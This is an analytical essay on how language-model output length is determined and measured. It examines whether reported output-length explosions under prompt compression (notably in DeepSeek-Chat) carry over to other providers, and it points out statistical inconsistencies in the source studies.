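# Do Findings About Language-Model Output Length Carry Over from One Provider to Another?

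## What output length is and what decides it

A large language model generates text in response to an input called the prompt. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) cut prompts to 30% of their length and reported that DeepSeek-Chat's average output grew from 21 to 798 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged between 20 and 39 tokens no matter how much of the prompt Johnson removed.

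### How an output comes to its end

Most language models generate text one token at a time. Software called a tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens. Tokenisers differ between companies, so the same sentence can count as more tokens in one model than in another. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the prompt and everything generated so far.

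One entry in the vocabulary stands for no text at all. This is the end-of-sequence token, and once it comes up the response is essentially complete, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the procedure, puts it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) turns this into a definition of length:

L = min{t ≥ 1 : x_t = EOS}

Here x_t is the token drawn at step t and EOS is the end-of-sequence token, so the length L is the first step at which EOS appears.

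If we simplify by assuming that the chance of stopping is the same number p at every step, the probability that the output ends exactly at step t is (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, and the mean length is 1/p. By this formula, Johnson's 21 tokens correspond to a stopping chance of about 4.8% per step, and the 798 tokens to about 0.13%. A difference of less than five percentage points in the stopping chance at every step is therefore enough to change the mean length 38-fold.

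In real text, the chance of stopping is not constant. For example, a model that has opened a JSON object, a block of structured data inside curly brackets, is very unlikely to stop before the closing bracket. The scheduling study took 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated 100 responses to each. A constant-chance curve fitted the lengths for only 10.7% of the prompts, while a curve with a much heavier tail of long outputs fitted 93.1%. On average, the 90th percentile of length was 4.62 times the median, compared with about 3.3 times if the chance were constant.

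The study's explanation is that different runs of one prompt take different paths, some of which have a low chance of stopping. If, for example, half of all runs have a 5% chance of stopping at each step and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the mean length is 510 tokens but the median is only 57. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this effect in two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In repeated runs with the same model, prompt and settings, the longest output was about two to four times the median length for the six example prompts shown. One output per prompt is therefore weak evidence of how long a model's outputs usually are, and a few very long outputs can greatly raise the mean.

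The prompt still makes some output lengths more likely than others before generation starts. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict total length from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. On ordinary-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. They also had one model give ten answers to each test question in a set of school mathematics problems. Answer lengths differed from the median for the same question by an average of 30 to 35 tokens, depending on the calculation, and no predictor that uses only the prompt can eliminate that spread.

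Diffusion language models instead refine all positions of a text together over several passes. In one example in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model had almost ruled out text beyond position 55 after its first pass, before it had settled the wording. The finished response was 50 tokens long.

### Caps, temperature, system prompts and hidden reasoning

The output cap is the maximum number of output tokens that a request allows. The service stops generating when it reaches the cap, even in mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels that show how a response ended, such as "end_turn" for a natural end and "max_tokens" for the cap. Other labels cover cases such as a stop phrase that the developer chose or a full context window (the limit on prompt and output together). Anyone who measures length needs this label, because an output cut off at 1,000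 tokens shows only that the full text would have been at least that long, which statisticians call censoring. Merzouk and colleagues dropped such outputs, so their results describe only texts that ended by themselves.

Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values exaggerate the differences, and close to 0 the most likely token nearly always wins. If a step has only two options, 95% to continue and 5% to stop, a temperature of 0.5 in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, which lowers the chance of stopping to about 0.28%. If every step were like that, the mean length would rise from 20 tokens to about 360. At the natural end of an answer, where stopping is already the most likely option, a low temperature makes stopping more certain, so lowering the temperature can make an answer longer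 or shorter. An experimenter would like to hold temperature equal across models, but some services do not allow it. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message that rejects any value other than 1 for a GPT-5 model.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application's developer places before the user's text, usually where the user can't see them. It may well include an instruction about length, and such instructions work. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on five datasets and found many responses substantially longer than necessary. Simple prompt instructions about length and content reduced energy use by 25–60% while preserving quality. Two tests that use the same question with different system prompts therefore give the models different inputs.

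Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which the user does not see, before or between parts of the visible answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI bills them as output and counts them towards the cap, so a request can hit its cap before any visible text appears. A 20-token answer that follows 2,000 tokens of reasoning therefore counts as 2,020 tokens of output. Developers can adjust the amount of reasoning with a "reasoning effort" setting, whose default depends on the model. Hidden reasoning probably does not explain Johnson's result, because the name "deepseek-chat" has referred to a mode without it since August 2025, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

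### Company, model, snapshot and host

Johnson calls the effect "provider-dependent", but people use "provider" loosely to mean a company, a model, a version of a model or a service. Strictly, the provider is the company that trains a model and offers it under its own name, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. One company offers several models at a time, and their outputs may not be similar in length. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 as the default snapshot. The host is the service that runs the model and answers requests.

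A model's name does not always identify the snapshot. DeepSeek's change log shows that "deepseek-chat" pointed to at least eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026, from the V2 series to V4-Flash, so readers need the test date to know which snapshot produced a result for "DeepSeek-Chat". Such changes can affect output length. In October 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-flash" and reported that the new version produced shorter outputs. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the numbers produced by training) behind a model ID stay fixed, but adds that changes to the surrounding router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

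The host is easiest to overlook with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 services, which they call providers, in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which presents a method for auditing hosts, points out that a familiar model name on such a service is only a claim. The host may run an older version, a cheaper substitute, different decoding software or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

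Comparing one DeepSeek model with one OpenAI model changes the company, the model and the snapshot together, and usually the host as well. Even a large, real difference in length between them may give no reason to expect the same from the next DeepSeek model.

Differences in length can arise at four layers:

- Training sets a model's usual length, because the example answers and ratings used in it affect when the end-of-sequence token becomes likely.
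- The prompt, including the system prompt, supplies the task and any instruction about length.
- Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into actual tokens, adds chance and the effect of temperature.
- Service settings such as the output cap and the default reasoning effort limit or extend whatever the other layers would produce.

### Why length matters

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* price list gives $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so each extra output token cancels the saving from removing six input tokens. At that ratio, if output grew from 21 to 798 tokens, shortening the prompt would save money only if it removed more than 4,600 tokens.

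Longer outputs also take more time, because a language model generates tokens one after another, and they can delay shorter requests waiting on the same machine. Johnson estimates that generating a token uses roughly three to five times as much energy as reading a token of the prompt. The estimate comes from a model of energy use that Johnson checked against measurements on local machines, because outsiders cannot meter the hardware behind a commercial service.

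Extra text also burdens the reader, at least where it adds nothing. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which people preferred short answers for simple tasks. They measure verbosity as the text beyond a minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and complete enough for the question. By this measure, a 60-token reply to a question about the capital of France is more verbose than a 900-token proof with no surplus text. A rise from 21 to 798 tokens is therefore an increase in length, but whether it is also an increase in verbosity depends on what the extra tokens contain and what the task needed.

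Long answers can also distort evaluations that compare models. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, or train a reward model, a program whose scores for answers steer further training. Borisov and colleagues review evidence that both kinds of judge favour longer answers when quality is comparable. In one study they cite, the judge preferred long answers even when the long one was wrong and the short one right. If a change to the prompt lengthens only one model's answers, such a judge may rate that model as improved when its answers have only become longer.

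### What it means for a finding to generalise

A single-model evaluation is a study in which every measurement comes from one model. The label fits individual findings better than whole papers. Merzouk and colleagues showed in three models from different developers that a probe can partly predict total length from the end of the prompt. They also showed that altering the model's internal state along the direction the probe found can lengthen or shorten answers, but so far only in one model on one dataset.

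Saying that a finding generalises can mean that other models show a change in the same direction, of similar size, or with the same cause. A later trial, *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), found that heavily shortened prompts lengthened outputs by a factor of 1.03. If that small rise is real, it is in the same direction as Johnson's 38-fold increase, but the two differ too much in size for anyone to have budgeted for one case from the other.

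The same cause can also change length by very different amounts in two models. Suppose a shortened prompt lowers the chance of stopping at each token by four percentage points in both. If the first model starts from 5%, its mean length rises fivefold, from 20 tokens to 100. If the second starts from 20%, its mean rises from 5 tokens to 6.25, which an experimenter could easily miss. The results would look like a large effect in one model and almost none in the other, even though the mechanism is the same.

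Outputs of similar length can also have different causes. One model might respond to a damaged prompt with a longer answer that covers several possible readings, while another falls into a repetition loop and runs until it hits the cap. An instruction to be brief might well shorten the first output but not the second.

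## One reported length explosion and two attempts to repeat it

The 38-fold increase in DeepSeek-Chat's output comes from the first of three papers on prompt compression, or shortening a prompt to save input tokens, that Warren Johnson of the research group Plexor Labs released in March 2026. The retention ratio r is the share of the prompt that remains, so r = 0.3 keeps 30%. The expansion ratio is the output length under the shortened prompt divided by the output length under the full one. In the second paper, DeepSeek-Chat's expansion ratio at r = 0.3 was between 5 and 56, depending on the kind of prompt. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output length showed almost no change.

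### The first study

Johnson planned 28,428 requests to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat, and all but seven succeeded. The prompts came from five benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions with known answers. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python programming tasks, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and MMLU tests knowledge. Johnson used a crude compression method, keeping the first words of each prompt and dropping the rest. The retention ratio, or share of the prompt kept, was 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3.

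For DeepSeek-Chat, Johnson's estimate of energy use rose by 257% at r = 0.7, by 753% at r = 0.5 and by 2,140% at r = 0.3. For GPT-4o-mini it rose by 2.4%, fell by 26% and rose by 22% at the same three ratios.

The published comparison is narrower than the design. It covers 16,270 requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, with no results for Claude, so the conclusion that the effect depends on the provider rests on one model from each of two companies. The heading of the table that breaks results down by retention ratio gives 28,421 trials, but the rows add up to 15,993.

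Across both models, the share of tasks solved fell from 26.0% with full prompts to 1.5% when prompts were shortened to r = 0.7 and 0.2% at r = 0.3, so DeepSeek's extra text did not produce better answers. Answer quality declined by about 27% from the start of the run to the end. Johnson suggests that changes to the services or the order of requests may have caused this decline, and either could have affected the comparison between retention ratios.

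### The second study

In a pilot for the second study, compression instead shortened the average output on ten HumanEval prompts from 123 tokens to 68, an expansion ratio of 0.55.

Johnson then ran a larger experiment with three models, three benchmarks and four retention ratios. Each combination had 50 prompts, each sent three times at temperature 0, for a total of 5,400 requests. Mistral-Large, from the French company Mistral, replaced Claude, and the output cap was 1,024 tokens. The table shows mean output tokens with the full prompt and at r = 0.3, with the expansion ratio in brackets.

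| Model | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18.1 → 1,020.4 (56.4) | 25.0 → 131.0 (5.2) | 59.9 → 684.4 (11.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.4 → 38.8 (1.7) | 28.6 → 48.2 (1.7) | 33.3 → 70.2 (2.1) |
| Mistral-Large | 35.8 → 168.4 (4.7) | 38.4 → 162.2 (4.2) | 49.4 → 265.5 (5.4) |

GPT-4o-mini had looked unaffected in the first study, but in the second its outputs grew with every step of compression on all three benchmarks. At r = 0.3 they were about twice as long as with full prompts. Its estimated energy at r = 0.5, which had fallen by 26% in the first study, rose by between 2% and 7% in the second.

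Johnson gives three reasons why compressed prompts led to shorter outputs on HumanEval in the pilot but longer ones in the main experiment. The pilot had a higher output cap of 4,096 tokens, it used a system prompt that led to longer answers even without compression, and it had only ten prompts. The higher cap is an unlikely cause because it could only let outputs run longer. The system prompt is a more likely one. With full prompts, outputs averaged 123 tokens in the pilot and 25 in the main experiment, a factor of 4.9. With compressed prompts, they averaged 68 and 131, a factor of 1.9. Most of the reversal comes from the outputs to full prompts, which are the denominator of the expansion ratio. If the pilot's compressed prompts had also produced 131 tokens, its ratio would have been only 1.07.

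### Where the 38 comes from

According to the second study, MBPP supplied 73% of the prompts behind the first study's headline figure and HumanEval the other 27%. Applying those shares to the second study's DeepSeek averages gives:

(0.73 × 1,020.4 + 0.27 × 131.0) / (0.73 × 18.1 + 0.27 × 25.0) = 780 / 20 ≈ 39

This is very close to the original 798 / 21. HumanEval contributes 35 of the 780 tokens in the numerator, so the headline figure is almost entirely a result about MBPP. The same calculation gives 17.8 if the three benchmarks count equally and 5.2 for HumanEval alone. Each figure describes a different mix of prompts, so none is the "true" one for DeepSeek-Chat.

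MBPP accounts for 500 of the 1,164 problems in the first study's list of benchmarks, or 43%. If the 73% share is correct, the 38-fold figure leaves out GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, three of the five benchmarks that Johnson names.

### Does the model matter more, or the prompt?

Johnson argues that results differ between benchmarks because cutting an MBPP prompt removes the task itself, while a shortened HumanEval prompt still shows the name and inputs of the function to write. Johnson concludes that prompt structure is the main influence on the size of the expansion, and that the provider alone does not explain it.

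The nine expansion ratios in the table allow a test of that conclusion, which the paper does not carry out. The first step is to take the logarithm of each ratio, so that a doubling counts equally whether it starts from 2 or from 20. Each logarithm then splits into four parts:

log(ratio) = overall average + model effect + benchmark effect + remainder

The model effect is how far a model's average lies from the overall average, and the benchmark effect is the same for a benchmark. The remainder, or interaction, is what is left when a model reacts to one benchmark differently from what the two effects would predict. Squaring these parts and adding them up over the nine ratios shows how much of the total variation each accounts for:

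| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 69% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 11% |
| Interaction of model and benchmark | 20% |

The averages show the same pattern. The typical expansion ratio, converted back from logarithms, is 15.0 for DeepSeek-Chat, 4.7 for Mistral-Large and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini. By benchmark, it is 7.7 for MBPP, 5.1 for GSM8K and 3.3 for HumanEval. The ratio therefore varies about eightfold across models and a little over twofold across benchmarks.

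The output cap limits DeepSeek's ratio on MBPP, and Johnson suggests that without the cap the average output might exceed 2,000 tokens. Using 2,000 in the calculation lowers the models' share to 62% and raises the benchmarks' share to 13%. With DeepSeek excluded, 96% of the remaining variation is between GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large.

Johnson estimates that MBPP prompts keep the least of the instruction and HumanEval prompts the most, so Johnson's explanation also predicts that expansion should be largest on MBPP and smallest on HumanEval. DeepSeek's results follow that order. In GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large, however, GSM8K produced the largest expansion, and expansion on MBPP was only slightly larger than on HumanEval.

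Prompt structure seems to matter a great deal within DeepSeek, where the ratio on MBPP is nearly 11 times the ratio on HumanEval, but in the other two models the highest ratio is less than 1.3 times the lowest. The data are therefore better summarized by saying that models differ in how much they expand, and that one of them reacts very strongly to one kind of prompt. Three models and three benchmarks are too few to generalize these shares, since one more sensitive model or unusual benchmark could change them considerably. Parts of the second study itself also support this summary. Even with the benchmarks balanced, Johnson finds "a genuine provider effect" and describes the choice of model as the dominant way to make a system tolerate compression.

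### The trial on Claude

For *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, Johnson and Charles Lee used 1,199 instructions from a working system in which AI agents assign tasks to one another, instead of benchmarks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting results. They randomly assigned each instruction to one of six conditions: the full prompt, uniform compression at r = 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and two schemes that cut some parts of a prompt more heavily than others. They ran every instruction on the same snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0.

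Average output length fell from 916 tokens with full prompts to 788 at r = 0.8 and 664 at r = 0.5, then rose to 946 at r = 0.2. Cutting prompts in half thus shortened outputs by 28%, while cutting them to a fifth left outputs slightly longer on average than with full prompts. The expansion ratio at r = 0.2 was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.44. The data are compatible with anything from a 30% fall to a 44% rise, so they provide little evidence about whether strong compression lengthens Claude's outputs.

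A pilot with five instructions per condition had again produced different results. At r = 0.2, outputs shrank from 609 tokens to 161, a ratio of 0.26, while at r = 0.8 they grew to 811. Both effects changed direction in the full trial. Output lengths vary so much that a test with only five outputs per condition can easily produce an apparent explosion or collapse.

Only 358 of the full trial's 1,199 requests succeeded, mainly because the account ran out of credit, which left about 60 instructions per condition instead of the planned 200. The failures were spread almost evenly over the six conditions, so it is still reasonable to compare conditions on the instructions that succeeded. Those instructions are not typical of the full set, though. All 159 "breakdown" tasks, all 23 "execution" tasks and 176 of the 707 "implementation" tasks succeeded, but none from the other four types did. This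 pattern would be expected if the requests went out in alphabetical order of task type. The successful prompts averaged 76 tokens, compared with 180 in the full set.

An average ratio near 1 can also occur when some outputs get longer and others get shorter. At r = 0.2, most outputs had between 400 and 800 tokens, but 12 had more than 1,200. Johnson and Lee found that for many of these long outputs, compression had removed the description of an earlier task that the instruction referred to, or had broken up the instruction's numbered steps. Compression may therefore lengthen outputs for a minority of prompts. But these instructions might have produced long outputs anyway. This can't be ruled out because each instruction appears in only one condition, so the ratio compares different tasks.

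Johnson and Lee later sent all 299 instructions from the five compressed conditions to Claude again, this time uncompressed, and scored how similar in content the two answers to each instruction were. Comparing the lengths of those same answers would give an expansion ratio for each instruction, which would be much better evidence than the 1.03.

### Does the Claude result show that the effect depends on the model?

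The two experiments differ in much more than the model, but *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* treats the gap between 38 and 1.03 as confirmation that the explosion depends on the model.

| | DeepSeek-Chat, first study | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Programming benchmarks, mostly MBPP | Instructions between AI agents |
| Share of prompt kept | 30% | 20% |
| Output cap | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
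| What the prompt asks for | Only the code (MBPP) | A task done "as accurately and completely as possible" |
| Mean output, full prompt | 21 tokens | 916 tokens |

The last row matters most because outputs that already average 916 tokens can't become 38 times longer under a cap of 4,096. Even if every Claude output had reached the cap, the expansion ratio would have been about 4.5. A larger trial with the same cap could have ruled out a moderate expansion, but it couldn't have shown one as large as DeepSeek's.

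The second study's pilot is closer to the Claude trial than the headline result is. Like the Claude trial, it had a cap of 4,096 tokens and a system prompt that led to fairly long answers. Johnson compares the pilot directly with DeepSeek's results in the main experiment. Its ratio was 0.55, lower than Claude's 1.03. Ten prompts are too few to conclude that DeepSeek expands less than Claude, but they are enough to show that comparing 38 with 1.03 can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test conditions. The second study's table is better evidence that models differ, because three models received the same prompts under the same cap.

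### Numbers that cannot be right

That evidence also has serious problems. The second study reports average lengths, standard deviations (how widely lengths spread around the average), and the share of outputs that reached the cap. These three figures constrain one another, and in many places they are incompatible.

For DeepSeek on MBPP at r = 0.3, outputs average 1,020.4 tokens, and the table gives a standard deviation of 98.7. That standard deviation is impossible, because outputs are capped at 1,024 tokens. With that average and cap, the spread is greatest if every output is either empty or at the cap, and even then the standard deviation is only √(1,020.4 × 3.6), or about 61.

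The share of outputs at the cap in the same row looks wrong. If 74% of the outputs had 1,024 tokens, the other 26% must have averaged about 1,010 for the overall mean to be 1,020.4. About a quarter of the outputs would then have ended on their own just before the cap, which is hard to believe. The 74% may belong to a different set of data, because elsewhere in the paper Johnson gives it as the share for all of DeepSeek's outputs at r = 0.3 in the first study, where it would fit the average of 798 well.

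A similar check gives a minimum. If a share p of the outputs is at the cap, the standard deviation must be at least

√(p / (1 − p)) × (cap − mean)

because outputs at the cap lie far above the average and pull the spread up with them. For DeepSeek on GSM8K at r = 0.3, 45% of outputs reached the cap and the mean was 684.4, so the standard deviation must be at least 307. The table gives 248.2. On HumanEval, with 8% at the cap and a mean of 131.0, the minimum is 263 and the table gives 67.4.

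The standard deviation is impossible for all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and retention ratio in the table where any output reached the cap, seven for DeepSeek and seven for Mistral-Large. Rounding of the percentages can't explain this, because most of the gaps are far too large. The averages could still be correct if only the standard deviations or the shares at the cap are wrong, but we can't tell from the table alone which figures to trust.

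The share of tasks solved is even harder to explain. Every MBPP prompt opens with the same 13 words, which consist of instructions to write a Python function and provide only the code, then a lead-in to the task. The prompts average 30 words, so compression to r = 0.3 would reduce nearly all of them to the same eight or nine words, with none of the task. Yet according to the table, GPT-4o-mini solved 75% of the MBPP tasks in this condition, and 78% at r = 0.5, where the prompts had room for perhaps two words of the task.

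This affects the length results too. If the shortened prompts were nearly identical, the 56-fold increase shows how DeepSeek responded to a single incomplete request that Johnson sent 150 times. We would learn very little from it about how DeepSeek responds to 50 different damaged prompts. However, the first study lists an average MBPP prompt length of 120 tokens, four times the figure in the second. If the prompts were that long, part of the task might have survived the cut, but then the second study's explanation of why MBPP is so vulnerable would be wrong.

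The two studies also disagree about how well the models did. At r = 0.3, the first study's 0.2% corresponds to about eight solved tasks in 3,996 requests, and roughly half of those requests went to GPT-4o-mini. At the second study's rates, GPT-4o-mini alone should have solved around 1,500. Different scoring methods might explain part of this, but a difference that large would mean at least one of the methods was not working. The output lengths with full prompts also look odd. GPT-4o-mini reportedly solved 85% of the uncompressed MBPP tasks with outputs averaging 22 tokens, barely enough for the first line of a Python function and one short line of code.

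Even the number of requests is in some doubt. Johnson's funding application on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, gives a total of "4,800+" trials for the whole research programme, but the first study alone reports 28,421 and the second 5,400. The application lists both papers, but its total seems to leave them out, because the counts it gives for three other papers (2,650, 1,800 and 358) already add up to 4,808. The application also describes DeepSeek's output as stable on HumanEval, where the second study reports a fivefold increase.

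A list of the individual requests with their token counts would answer most of these questions. The second study's data statement offers only the measurements and code for its energy calibration, which used a small model on rented hardware, not the 5,400 requests. Running a new test may be easier than reconstructing the old one. Hybos (2026), in *Compression Energy Paradox*, outlines a small replication of the first study that takes an afternoon and costs about €15.

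Until better data exist, the figures 38, 56 and 17.8 are not reliable enough for planning a budget or estimating how strongly DeepSeek models react. Neither is the 69% share of variation between models, which can't be more accurate than Johnson's table, though it does show that Johnson's conclusion about prompt structure doesn't follow from that table. It remains plausible that a version of DeepSeek-Chat often wrote until it reached the cap when most of its prompt was removed, and that GPT-4o-mini did so rarely or never. Both studies report that pattern, but they come from the same author and probably share much of the same method. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) independently supports the general idea that shorter prompts can backfire, having found that compressing the input raised costs across several models and datasets. That makes a rise in output length more believable, but it doesn't support a 38-fold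 rise.

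## Measuring length so that models can be compared

Anyone who repeats Johnson's comparison has to decide what to count as length, where to set the output cap and how to average the results. Each choice can create a difference between two providers' models or hide one.

### Tokens and characters

Because tokenisers differ, two outputs with equal token counts can contain different amounts of text. To measure this effect, *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores accuracy and output length together, counted all of one model's output on its questions with the tokenisers of several mainstream models. The totals differed by at most 10%, far less than the 26-fold gap in length between two models of similar accuracy. But the paper names neither the model nor the tokenisers, and its questions cover only mathematics, programming and science, so other text could produce larger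 differences.

At least one newer tokeniser exceeds the 10%. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and warned that the same input could become roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. The software developer Simon Willison counted 5,039 tokens in one long system prompt with Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7, a factor of 1.46. Fast.io's guide, *Claude Tokenizer*, cites Anthropic's documentation for an increase of roughly 30% and adds that developers moving to Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 also need to measure their prompts again. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports that costs on the host OpenRouter rose by 12–27% when usage shifted from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except on short prompts. Costs also depend on how much a model writes, so this range does not measure the tokeniser alone.

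The change of tokeniser also affects comparisons within one company. Du and colleagues report that average output fell from 28,582 tokens with Opus 4.6 to 7,481 with Opus 4.7, a factor of 3.8. If the new tokeniser produces 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, the text itself shrank by a factor of 5.2, and the token counts understate the reduction.

An expansion ratio divides two counts from the same tokeniser, so most of this distortion cancels out. Some remains if changing the prompt also changes the kind of text, for example from bare code to code with explanations. The ratio for the same two texts could then differ by up to 35% between tokenisers. That difference hardly matters for a 38-fold increase, but it is more than ten times the 3% increase in the Claude trial.

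The remedy is to report characters as well as tokens. Words also work for ordinary prose, but not for code. Token counts are still necessary because services set caps and prices in tokens. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) compares charges instead. GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the paper uses that figure only to rank the models. The charges were $27 and $12 respectively. Charges are the right measure for a budget and are in the same unit for every provider, but they combine length with price, so they don't show how much a model writes. Here, a fivefold gap in tokens becomes a 2.25-fold gap in charges.

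### Billed and visible length

A character count covers only the text that a service returns. In *CAVEWOMAN*, GPT-5.4's answers to a set of yes/no questions averaged about 56 visible tokens, but OpenAI billed about 198, or 3.5 times as many, because it also charged for hidden reasoning. The ratio of billed to visible tokens averaged 2.9 over five benchmarks, while for GPT-4o and two Claude models the two counts were the same. The paper lists the snapshot behind "GPT-5.4" as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so the figures may describe the older GPT-5.

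If a changed prompt doubles those 56 visible tokens and leaves the 142 hidden ones unchanged, the expansion ratio is 2 in visible tokens but only 1.28 in billed tokens. If it doubles the hidden tokens and leaves the visible ones unchanged, the visible ratio is 1 and the billed ratio is 1.72. An experimenter who counts visible text for one provider and billed tokens for another could therefore find a difference between two models that behave identically.

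Visible length and total length can differ by as much as the token cap. When *CAVEWOMAN* instructed Kimi-K2.6, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to give clipped answers, the model returned no visible text on 99–100% of the questions and used every token the cap allowed.

Published definitions do not always make clear whether length includes hidden reasoning tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) defines length as all generated tokens, including reasoning, but later lists hidden reasoning tokens among those its count leaves out. For models that hide their reasoning, counts with and without these tokens could differ by a factor of three or more.

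### The largest ratio a cap allows

No output can be longer than the cap. If C is the cap and O the average output length under the original prompt, then

largest possible expansion ratio = C / O

*Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026), the second of the compression studies, capped output at 1,024 tokens. The table shows each expansion ratio at r = 0.3 next to the largest ratio that cap allowed.

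| Model | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.4 of 56.6 | 5.2 of 41.0 | 11.4 of 17.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 of 45.7 | 1.7 of 35.8 | 2.1 of 30.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.7 of 28.6 | 4.2 of 26.7 | 5.4 of 20.7 |

DeepSeek's 56.4 is practically the maximum that the cap allowed given its very short original answers, so it does not show how long DeepSeek would have written without the cap. The cap made a 38-fold expansion impossible for all three models on GSM8K, and for Mistral-Large on every benchmark. GPT-4o-mini had room for a 46-fold expansion on MBPP but reached only 1.7, so the cap does not explain its stability.

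In the Claude trial, output could grow at most 4.5-fold, from 916 tokens to the cap of 4,096. A 38-fold expansion would have needed a cap of at least 34,800 tokens. The tokeniser also affects how much text fits under a cap. If a new tokeniser produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, 1,024 of its tokens hold only as much text as about 760 tokens from the old one.

A cap that changes between conditions causes more trouble. *CAVEWOMAN* lowered its cap from 400 tokens for full prompts to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20 as compression increased. On a set of common-sense questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's average output went from 170 tokens to 192, 181, 147 and 20. The last two averages are 98% and 100% of their caps, so nearly all of those outputs must have ended at the limit or just short of it. We therefore can't tell from them whether heavy compression would have made Haiku's answers shorter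 or longer without the caps.

### Estimating what lies beyond the cap

Dropping censored outputs, those that reached the cap, makes the average too low. Dropping failed requests has the same effect if long requests fail more often, and Du and colleagues average only over requests that ended without an error. In their results, GPT-5.4 used 659 tokens per mathematics question at high reasoning effort and 4,646 at low effort, although higher effort should use more tokens. The averages for the three subjects match the overall average only if about 18 of the 100 mathematics questions are missing at high effort, and those may well have been the longest.

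If the average includes capped outputs at their capped length, it measures how many tokens a request uses under that cap. Two models with the same cap can be compared on this average, but it doesn't measure how long their outputs would be without the cap.

To estimate the full length, Johnson proposes Tobit regression. This method assumes that full lengths follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then looks for the values of μ and σ that best fit both the lengths of the outputs that ended by themselves and the number that reached the cap. The estimate of the uncensored mean is simply μ. The paper, however, prints this formula:

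mean length of outputs below the cap = μ + σ × φ(α) / Φ(α), with α = (C − μ) / σ

φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of α. The formula describes only the outputs that ended before the cap, so it cannot produce the uncensored mean of more than 2,000 tokens that Johnson suggests for MBPP. It also has a plus sign where there should be a minus. With μ = 2,000, σ = 1,000 and a cap of 1,024, the correct formula gives 494 tokens. The printed one gives 3,506, which is impossible for outputs shorter than 1,024. Johnson's software may have done the calculation correctly, but readers cannot check because the paper reports neither μ nor σ.

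Even a correct estimate depends on an assumption about lengths that no one observed. Suppose 74% of outputs reach a cap of 1,024 tokens and the natural logarithms of the full lengths follow a normal curve. The full outputs then average about 1,600 tokens if the standard deviation of those logarithms is 0.5, 3,200 if it is 1, and 27,000 if it is 2. The 26% of outputs that ended on their own give some information about the spread, but only if the others follow the same curve, which outputs stuck in a repetition loop probably don't.

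Survival methods don't assume that output lengths follow a particular curve, but they recover less information. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early, estimates the share of outputs still running at each length, up to the highest cap in the data. The median is known exactly if fewer than half of the outputs reach the cap, but if 74% do, nothing above the 26th percentile is known. Running the capped requests again with a higher cap is usually better than any of these corrections.

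Whatever the method, a comparison should report the share of outputs that hit the cap in a separate column. Kaiser and colleagues split a model's performance into the share of outputs that finish, the share of finished outputs that are correct, and the average length. They capped prompt and output together at 32,768 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini had almost the same accuracy, 75% and 76%, but averaged 14,416 and 6,232 tokens. Gemini was usually right when it finished but often hit the cap, so its average understates how long its outputs would have been without the cap.

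### Means, medians and logarithms

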